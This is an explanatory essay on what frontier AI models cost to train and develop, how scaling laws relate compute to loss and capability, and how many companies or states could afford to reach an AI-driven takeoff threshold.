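# Training cost, AI capability and the number of actors able to build frontier models

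## The question and the argument behind it

Training cost is the money a developer spends to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model. For the most capable general-purpose models, it comes to hundreds of millions of dollars in data, computing and talent, and it has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for governments. The usual inference, in the words of the research group Epoch AI, is that only "a few large organizations can keep up". This inference matters most for a model so good at AI research that it sharply speeds up the development of its own successors. How many companies or states could build such a model depends partly on its training cost, and any estimate of that cost is for now an extrapolation from the cost of weaker models.

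### Terms

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training run sets those numbers by adjusting them little by little over weeks or months to improve the outputs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations the run takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, as Pilz, Heim and Brown note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023).

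Training now has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as programming jobs, and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring attempts. Reinforcement learning involves a great deal of inference, which means running a model to get outputs, because the model has to be run for every attempt. A machine used for pretraining has to hold the model in memory, calculate adjustments to it and stay synchronised with all the other machines. But a machine that only generates attempts for reinforcement learning can be a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory and an ordinary internet connection, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025).

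Thousands of scattered machines could contribute to one training run, so the term "actor" needs a definition. An actor here is a company, state or group that decides on a training run and pays for it. A company that only rents access to another's model is a customer, not an actor. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached at a given time.

A takeoff is a period in which AI systems speed up AI development so much that capability rises far faster than before. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion", as Ord recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses Good's phrase for AI-driven progress that compresses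 years of advances into months or less. In its account, better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds still better systems. This loop speeds up only if the extra research labour more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The takeoff threshold is the level of capability at which this acceleration begins.

In September 2026 Chan and colleagues judged that AI systems had not reached the threshold but were probably approaching it. Two months later the evaluation group METR published its findings on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Cotra's summary, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), capability at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and automation was probably most of the reason the faster pace was continuing. Doubling the pace is still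 far from fitting years of progress into months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have little basis for judging the cause.

The number of actors past the threshold matters because of what they could do to each other and to everyone else. Chan and colleagues argue that states, companies and branches of government can check one another only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest. Ord adds that a takeoff would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo describes a more comfortable picture before arguing against it: growth spreads across many projects, and the runners-up, only slightly weaker than the front-runner,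 band together against it. The industry now looks something like that. Cotra observed in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another. But a gap of a few months, which is small at the ordinary pace of progress, might be very large during a takeoff.

### Two questions about cost

People arguing about the price of AI often conflate the cost of building a model better than any that exists with the cost of reaching today's level of capability later, when chips and methods have improved.

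Pilz and colleagues treat the making of a model as two conversions: hardware turns dollars into operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance. Performance is then a function of the money invested, p = f(i), and the graph of that function at a given date is the cost curve. The price of the next performance level lies further right on this year's curve, while the price of today's level in two years' time lies on the curve that will hold then. Cheaper chips and better algorithms lower the price of a fixed level (the access effect) and raise the performance a fixed budget buys (the performance effect).

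The answers can move in opposite directions, because the most capable models can become more expensive to train while less capable ones become cheaper. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to more training compute, while the compute needed for modest levels of capability fell by factors of up to 8,000. That analysis leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so it may miss some of the recent change in methods. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) forecasts that the cost of a frontier-class run will rise from roughly $1.5 billion in 2026 to $18 billion or $38 billion in 2030, depending on the supply of memory chips, while the cost of a "good-enough" replica falls towards $5 million. These are scenario figures and could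 be far off.

The confusion was at its worst over DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that released a reasoning model named R1 in January 2025. R1 matched a level of capability that OpenAI had already reached with o1, a reasoning model it previewed in September 2024. R1's cost is therefore evidence of how fast an existing level gets cheaper to match, but not of what the next level will cost. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) nonetheless compares R1's reported training cost of under $6 million with forecasts of $5–10 billion for a frontier run, and calls the low figure a "structural refutation" of the idea that cost protects the leaders.

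Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made much the same reply at the time. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he guessed that the cost of a given level of capability had been falling about fourfold a year, so a cheap model that came close to American ones seven to ten months older was roughly what the trend predicted. He expected developers to put the savings into smarter models and go on spending billions. I think this answers the claim of refutation, but it doesn't answer the objection that if a follower can match a leader within months for a small fraction of the money, the leader's spending has bought a lead of only a few months.

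### The argument for few actors

The case that only a few actors will reach a takeoff seldom appears in full. It needs four premises:

1. Capability rises predictably with spending.
2. The takeoff threshold lies further along the same curve.
3. Reaching the threshold will cost more than all but a few actors can pay.
4. Those who cannot pay have no cheaper route that gets them there in time.

If all four hold, only a few actors will reach the threshold.

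Amodei's essay contains nearly the whole argument. He illustrated the curve with a $1 million model that solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model that solves 40% and a $100 million model that solves 60%. He placed AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" further up the curve, at millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and expected several American companies to build it, most likely in 2026 or 2027. He thought whether China would too depended on its getting the chips. He expected a "bipolar" world if it did and a "unipolar" one, at least for a while, if it didn't. He was arguing for export controls on chips, and he runs one of the companies he expected to build such AI, so the essay is a statement of the argument more than an independent test of it.

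Returns are predictable only if the next tenfold increase in spending buys a substantial improvement that could have been foreseen. In *Three Observations*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, claims that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it, over many orders of magnitude. On a logarithmic curve, each equal gain costs a constant multiple of the last one, which is why the argument expects such large sums. However, Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, a direct measure such as a model's error in predicting text, from capability, the real problems it can solve. Performance improves continuously, while capabilities may emerge abruptly. A takeoff depends on a capability, and steady improvement in prediction error may give little warning of when that capability will arrive.

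The premise about the same curve would be false if a takeoff required a new method that no amount of spending on present methods could replace. A milder version of this happened in 2024, when developers began to scale up reinforcement learning. They started at the bottom of a new curve, where, by Amodei's account, spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and several companies could suddenly build good reasoning models. He expected this to end as everyone moved up the curve. But if a future method took its users past the threshold while it was still cheap, many actors could cross it.

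The premise about money would be false if the threshold were close to what many developers can already spend, or if enough companies and states could raise a larger sum. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites projections of $1–3 billion per model for the frontier of late 2027, which many governments could afford. Far fewer could afford tens of billions. Money is also not always enough. Amodei's doubt about China concerned the supply of chips, which export controls can restrict however much a buyer offers.

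The last premise would be false if a follower could copy, download, steal or wait for what the leader had paid to discover before the leader's head start became decisive. Copying includes distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Downloading requires an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published. The later price of reaching today's capability level matters to the argument because it bears on this premise. A cheap replica of last year's model does not lower the price of crossing the threshold first, but it is good evidence of how long the first actor will be alone. What counts as "in time" depends on the speed of the takeoff, since a year's delay might be harmless if the takeoff were slow but end a rival's chances if it were fast.

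### Three developers on one curve

An invented example shows how much the number of developers able to build a model depends on the capability threshold and the date. Three developers have $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion to spend on a model, which today buys them 40, 50 and 60 points respectively on some scale of capability. Every tenfold increase in spending adds 10 points, and the price of any given level falls tenfold every two years. The example borrows three simplifications from Pilz and colleagues, who use a similar trio: budgets stay constant, everyone shares every improvement in efficiency, and each developer has only the models it trains itself.

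| Takeoff threshold | Price today | Developers able to reach it today | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | $100 million | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 50 points | $1 billion | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 60 points | $10 billion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 70 points | $100 billion | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

At the 60-point threshold, one developer qualifies today. In two years the price has dropped to $1 billion and two developers qualify, and in four years three do. Someone who expects takeoff to involve a single actor and someone who expects it to be open to all could both be reading this row correctly, at different dates.

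Moving the threshold changes when the first developer reaches it, but the interval between developers depends only on their budgets and how fast prices fall. In years, the interval is log(ratio of budgets) ÷ log(yearly fall in price). A tenfold difference in budget gives two years here. With the fourfold yearly fall that Amodei guessed, it would give 20 months, and a rival with half the leader's budget would be six months behind.

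Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI does all the research, progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months if returns to research stay at their historical rate and no other bottleneck appears. If the leader's takeoff went like that, the leader would be far past the threshold by the time a second developer, two years behind, crossed it.

The simplifications also affect the result. Frontier budgets have not stayed constant, and training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If the richest developer's budget grew slightly more slowly than that, tenfold every two years, while the other two budgets stayed constant, that developer would reach a 70-point threshold after one year instead of two. The second developer would still need four years, so the gap between them would widen from two years to three. Publication would have the opposite effect.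 If the leader released its model's parameters on the day it crossed the threshold, the other two would immediately have an equally capable model without paying to train it, although the one with $100 million could afford to run far fewer copies as researchers.

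## What it costs to build a frontier model

Each developer in that example had a single sum to spend on a model. Real developers pay several different bills, and people call at least four of them "the cost" of the model:

- The cost of the final training run is roughly the price of the chips' time during the run that produces the released model.
- The development cost is everything the developer spends to arrive at the model, including experiments, failed runs, data and staff.
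- The capital cost is the price of building and equipping the data centre, which will go on to train and run many other models.
- The yearly compute bill is all the computing a developer pays for in a year, including inference for its customers.

The cost of GPT-4 varies widely depending on what is counted. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the final training run cost $40 million and puts the hardware cost of the whole development at $90 million. The paper's cost shares imply a total of roughly $140–190 million with staff and energy included. Buying the hardware outright cost about $800 million.

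### The 2024 estimates

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), the first summary by Cottier and colleagues, covers up to 45 models, and their later paper covers 41. Each model was among the ten with the most training compute when it was released. Developers seldom publish what they spend, so the team estimated the costs in three ways.

Their main method measures how much value the chips lose during the final run. Chips remain useful afterwards, but they lose about 28% of their value a year as better ones come out. The hardware cost of a run is then approximately:

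value of one chip at the start × (total chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the continuous yearly rate of depreciation. A $20,000 chip used on a run for 100 days adds about $1,800 to the cost, before electricity, so a $40 million run could use $800 million of hardware.

The simpler method multiplies the chip-hours by what a cloud company would charge for them. Its estimates are about twice as high on average, which is probably too high for developers that own their chips or have private rental deals. But the estimated growth in costs from 2016 is similar under both methods, at 2.4-fold a year for the main method and 2.5-fold for the rental method, so the growth rate is more certain than the cost of any single model.

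The third method covers all of development, and Cottier and colleagues applied it to only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. They assumed that development took between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run. They estimated staff costs from typical pay, including company shares, and the number of people credited in each model's paper. Hardware made up 47–64% of the total (up to 67% in the first summary), staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. The staff share is the least certain of these. It was highest for Gemini Ultra, whose paper credits 941 contributors, and the team had to guess how much of their time most of them spent on the model. The totals exclude the cost of acquiring data and of the data centre building.

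Cottier and colleagues projected that the cost of the final training run would grow 2.4-fold a year, from $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The full development cost would be higher.

### Compute, chip prices and cost

More recent figures show faster growth. In November 2026 Epoch AI put the growth of frontier training compute at 5-fold a year since 2020, and the growth of chip performance per dollar at 1.49-fold a year since 2023. These two rates nearly fix the growth in cost, because the cost of a run is the number of operations it takes divided by the number of operations a dollar buys:

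growth in cost ≈ growth in compute ÷ growth in performance per dollar = 5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4

Epoch AI's own figure for growth in training cost is 3.5-fold a year. A small difference is expected because the inputs are rounded and cover different periods. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for about a quarter of the growth in compute, and higher spending accounts for the rest.

Over four years, growth of 2.4-fold a year multiplies costs by 33, while growth of 3.5-fold a year multiplies them by 150. The rates may differ partly because they cover different periods and sets of models. Cottier and colleagues started in 2016 and included the ten largest models at any time, while Epoch AI's compute trend starts in 2020 and includes the top five.

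Capital costs can rise more slowly than the cost of a run, because a longer run gets more work out of the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Dividing the 3.5-fold annual growth in the cost of a run by 1.4 suggests that the hardware behind a frontier run has become about 2.5 times as expensive each year, which is also the rate Cottier and colleagues found for hardware purchases. Runs can't keep lengthening indefinitely, because beyond about nine months a developer would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027, give or take two years. If compute kept growing 5-fold a year after that, developers would need to add chips faster, and capital costs would rise as fast as the cost of a run.

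### What particular models cost

In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost around $500 million. It expected OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released the same year, to have cost slightly less.

Such figures are uncertain. Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5 using satellite images of the data centre and other indirect evidence. It estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the three low figures gives $130 million, the three high figures give $1.2 billion, and middle values give about $400 million. The three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so the true uncertainty is narrower than that range, but the $400 million estimate could still be off by more than a quarter.

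GPT-5 then broke the pattern, because OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI focused on post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning. New methods for reasoning models had made post-training so productive that a developer could cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now match what previously took $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI didn't immediately apply the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale, probably because that would have taken more experiments, data and time than it had.

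The most expensive run does not always produce the best model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, even though the largest runs were growing fivefold a year. A model with a cheaper final run can still cost more to develop. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5, including experiments, because OpenAI's spending on research computing was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

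The costs of 2026's flagship models have to be extrapolated from those of earlier models. If costs have grown 3.5-fold a year since Grok 4, the largest training runs of mid-2026 cost about $1.75 billion. That is close to the $1.5 billion that *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry* assumes for the year. Neither figure describes an actual model, and a flagship can cost far less than the trend implies, as GPT-5 did.

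### Why the final run is the smaller part

A developer can't know in advance which design, mix of data or training method will work best in a huge run, so it tries many at a smaller scale. "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing," said Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, on a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Developers also use compute to generate training data and on models they never release.

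In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how the cost of the final training runs behind each company's released models compares with its spending on R&D compute at OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. R&D compute is computing used for research and development rather than for serving customers.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share that went to final training runs |
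|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The spending of the two Chinese companies comes from the documents they published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each period of spending to the models released a quarter later, since companies pay for a model's computing some months before it comes out. They then converted the training compute of each model into dollars:

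cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on the chips Denain and Wu assumed takes about 11 million chip-hours, which costs about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. They knew neither the utilisation nor the price for each run, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times, drawing values mostly from 15–35% for utilisation (lower for reinforcement learning) and $1.50–3.00 for price.

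OpenAI's figure depends on press reports about documents the company showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The documents gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, which was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. Had it assumed four years, the total would be $7 billion and the final runs' share about 7%. An error in GPT-4.5's estimated cost could matter more, because that run makes up most of the final-run spending. But even if it cost $1.2 billion, final runs would be only about a quarter of the total.

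MiniMax's share is less certain because about 40% of its estimated training compute comes from Hailuo 02, a video model whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but this is too low because the total still includes the experiments behind them. MiniMax's higher share may mean that followers can skip some experiments, but Z.ai doesn't fit that explanation, and three companies are too few to settle it.

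These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations would be different. A dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run, because failed jobs and waits between runs leave chips idle more often.

Given the new shares, Cottier and colleagues' assumption that total development compute is at most four times that of the final run also looks too low. At these three companies, R&D compute spending was between four and ten times the cost of the final runs. The comparison isn't exact, because a company's yearly spending includes research for future models. Still, doubling the cost of the final run will probably give far too low an estimate of what a frontier model costs.

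### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The figure of under $6 million that people cited for R1 was for training V3, the model on which DeepSeek later built R1. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the cost as $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, and most of the rest went to training the model to handle longer texts.

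DeepSeek's figure is believable as the cost of V3's final training run. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, or chunk of text, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To finish that in 2.664 million chip-hours, the chips had to run at about 23% of their peak speed, well within the range Denain and Wu assume.

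DeepSeek stated in the same report that the sum excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes staff, data and the purchase of the chips. If V3's final run was the same fraction of DeepSeek's research computing as at the three companies above, that computing would have cost between $25 million and $58 million in total. This estimate is crude because those fractions cover a year's work on several models. Amodei cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation as those that trained V3, worth about $1 billion. At that price, the 2,048 chips used for V3 would have cost about $41 million.

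DeepSeek was honest about what its figure covered, and the mistake was to compare it with other kinds of cost. Comparing $5.6 million with the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024 makes DeepSeek look almost 900 times as efficient. A fairer comparison is between the training compute of V3 and that of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 1–5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or about 3 to 15 times as much as V3. DeepSeek's saving was impressive, but much smaller than the headlines implied.

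### Data centres and yearly bills

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, and the operating cost at $0.9 billion a year. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI also gives a typical figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $30 billion per gigawatt if power for cooling and other overheads is included. A quoted price per gigawatt can therefore vary by almost half depending on which power it refers to.

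Epoch AI converts this capital into a yearly cost by spreading it over the life of the equipment and adding a return for investors. Each $1 billion of servers and networking costs $240 million a year, and each $1 billion of buildings costs $130 million. With operating costs, the whole site costs about $8.5 billion a year. Electricity is only about $0.6 billion of that on Epoch AI's assumptions, so cheap power does little to make the project affordable. The yearly cost depends far more on how long the servers last, falling from $13 billion if they last three years to $7 billion if they last seven.

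A four-month training run that used the whole site would therefore cost about $2.8 billion, less than a tenth of the cost of building the site. The rest of the machines' time can go to experiments, customers or the next model.

Developers often rent computing instead of building their own data centers. OpenAI owned hardly any of its computing in 2024 and rented it from cloud companies, which turned the capital cost into part of its yearly expenses. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. About half of that, $5.0 billion, went on short-term commitments, which the company described in its stock-market filing as costing "significantly more" than its multi-year ones, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Multi-year contracts are cheaper but oblige the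 developer to keep paying for years. Anthropic's commitments had reached about $895 billion, most of it for compute and infrastructure, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

Developers' yearly spending on compute has grown faster than the cost of a training run. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that its spending has grown about 4-fold a year since then, compared with 3-fold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and more than that in the third quarter alone. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

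Much of this money pays for serving customers. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, out of $9.7 billion in total expenses. Inference brings in revenue, so spending on it is a poor measure of what a newcomer would have to pay to build a model. But a developer without that revenue has to fund its research some other way. MiniMax took in $53 million in the first nine months of 2025 and spent $314 million, while Z.ai took in $27 million in six months and spent $312 million. By contrast, Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 nearly covered its operating expenses of $17.5 billion.

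### Who seems able to pay

| What "the cost" covers | Around 2023 | 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $40 million (GPT-4) | About $500 million (Grok 4) |
| Development | $140–190 million (GPT-4) | About $5 billion of R&D compute in a year (OpenAI, 2024) |
| Capital | $800 million of hardware (GPT-4) | $38 billion (one-gigawatt data centre) |
| Yearly compute bill | $433 million (Anthropic, 2023) | Nearly $40 billion (Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 at a yearly rate) |

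A company or government with $1 billion to spend could pay for Grok 4's final training run twice. The same money would cover a fifth of OpenAI's R&D compute for 2024, or about nine days of Anthropic's computing at its third-quarter rate. Depending on which cost is used for comparison, this actor is either a plausible frontier developer or far from being one.

The same problem affects *Sovereign by necessity?*, which projects a cost of $1–3 billion per model for late 2027. Many governments could afford that. But if the figure covers only the final run, and final runs remain between a tenth and a quarter of R&D compute, the R&D compute for such a model would cost between $4 billion and $30 billion. Far fewer governments would pay that, especially year after year.

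Development cost is the most relevant figure for the first actor to reach a new level of capability, since nobody else has yet found out what works. For a follower that already knows what to do, the minimum is closer to the cost of the final run. Capital cost becomes decisive for an actor that can't rent computing, perhaps because export controls shut it out of the market or because it wants to keep the project secret. An actor that wants to run many copies of the finished model as researchers will need a large supply of computing after training, which makes the yearly bill more relevant.

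Developers do not need to have all of this money before they start. The largest are planning infrastructure that costs far more than their profits, yet *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth. Lenders and investors will advance tens of billions of dollars to a company whose revenue has grown more than tenfold in a year. They have much less reason to fund a company like Z.ai, whose costs are more than ten times its revenue, even if it could afford the final training run.

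## Whether the cost of the next level can be read off the last

The costs given so far are for models that already exist. Estimating the cost of a more capable model means assuming that spending will keep increasing capability at the same rate as before, which is the first premise of the argument that few actors will be able to build frontier models. Researchers have measured how a model's error in predicting text falls as compute increases, and the relation is very regular over many orders of magnitude. The relation between lower error and the ability to do useful work is much less regular, which is the main reason cost forecasts have been wrong.

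### From compute to loss

During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average, over a large sample of text, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 14% would have a loss of about 2.

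Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models, ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. When they plotted loss against compute on logarithmic axes, the points fell on a straight line across eight orders of magnitude, which means that loss followed a power law. Loss was proportional to C^(−0.050), where C is training compute, so every tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%. The shape of the network had little effect, but the law held only while the model and its training data grew together, and returns shrank if either stayed fixed.

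The line has to flatten somewhere, because part of what people write is unpredictable. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built that floor into the law. They trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with three terms:

L = L₀ + P/N^a + Q/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L₀ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, P/N^a is the penalty for a model of limited size, and Q/D^b is the penalty for limited data. Compute is proportional to N × D, so on a fixed budget a larger model means less data. With the best compromise between the two, the formula reduces to

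L = A·C^(−α) + L₀

where α is the product of a and b divided by their sum. Hoffmann and colleagues' values give 0.339 × 0.285 ÷ 0.624 = 0.155. In the version that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use, the law is L = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

Spending can reduce only the part of the loss above the floor. Halving this reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.155), or roughly 90 times the compute. By this formula, the reducible loss is 0.29 at 10²³ FLOP, 0.15 at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 0.07 at about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If chip prices and methods never changed, a developer starting from GPT-4's cost of $40 million would pay $3.6 billion to halve the reducible loss once and more than $300 billion to halve it twice.

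The exponent is less certain than it looks in the formula, and a small error in it produces a large error in the predicted cost. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original software had stopped before reaching the best fit, which Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The corrected values give an α of 0.178, so a halving takes 49 times the compute instead of 90. Over two halvings, the cost estimates differ more than threefold, although both come from the same experiments.

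An earlier mistake had cost developers money. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times larger but its training data only 1.8 times larger. Several developers then trained huge models on only about 300 billion tokens, including DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should instead grow in equal proportion. One of their methods used runs of at most 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/190 of Gopher's compute. From such runs, they predicted that a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on more than four times the data, would do better for the same compute. They trained that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

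Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace most of the difference between the failed extrapolation and the successful one to two choices in the earlier work. Kaplan and colleagues used small models, and they left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model. Their law relating loss to compute also had no floor, and the formula above shows the effect. Total loss at around 10²⁰ FLOP falls with a local exponent of about 0.05, as Kaplan and colleagues measured, but at 10²⁵ FLOP the local exponent is 0.012. A straight line fitted at the smaller scale describes that scale well but predicts more than four times the improvement that the formula gives at the larger one.

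Hoffmann and colleagues' formula also becomes less accurate far outside the range of data it was fitted to. In tests in *Skaling* (2026), its errors on one set of runs were about three times as large far outside that range as inside it.

A new method can change the exponent. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that was common in language modelling before transformers. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The later improvements to transformers that the team tested cut the compute needed by about the same factor at every loss, so they left the exponent unchanged. The models were tiny, with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the size of the gap at today's scale is a guess. But a forecaster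 who had fitted a cost curve to LSTMs would have overestimated the cost of every later level, and by more at higher levels.

### From loss to capability

Customers pay for useful abilities rather than a low loss, and developers measure those abilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known answers. As compute grows, a benchmark score usually follows an S-curve, staying near zero at first, then climbing steeply and levelling off near 100%.

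Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, derive this shape from the scaling law, building on earlier work by Schaeffer and colleagues. If the reducible loss is ℓ per token, the chance of getting one token right is about e^(−ℓ). If an answer has T tokens and all of them must be right, the chance is e^(−ℓT). Here are the scores for two invented tasks, one with a one-token answer and the other with a twenty-token answer:

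| 90-fold increases in compute | Reducible loss per token | One-token answer | Twenty-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 82% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 90% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 95% | 37% |
| 4 | 0.025 | 98% | 61% |

The model improves at the same rate throughout. Its score on the short answer rises slowly, while its score on the long one stays close to zero for the first two rows and then rises sharply. Some of the abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models may also have been improving all along, with the progress hidden by tests that gave no credit for partly correct answers.

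This derivation is a good reply to the claim that capabilities are inherently unpredictable, but it only helps a forecaster who knows where on the S-curve a task lies. A takeoff would depend on AI systems finishing long pieces of research, which are more like the twenty-token answer than the one-token answer. To estimate the compute required, a forecaster would need to know how many steps the research has and how often a model fails at each, and there are no good figures for either. The derivation also treats errors as independent, so a model that corrects its own mistakes could succeed at long tasks much earlier than the table implies.

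A single benchmark is in any case useful only for a short stretch of progress, since weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near the top. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one long scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They give every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assume that

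score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They then find the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The published index stretches the resulting scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

The fit uses no information about compute. Even so, when Ho and colleagues looked at models built with the same recipe, capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute:

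capability = k·ln(compute) + b

Here k is the return on scaling, and b reflects the quality of the method. k could be estimated for only three model families, all from Meta's Llama series and each with four members. The estimates were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12.

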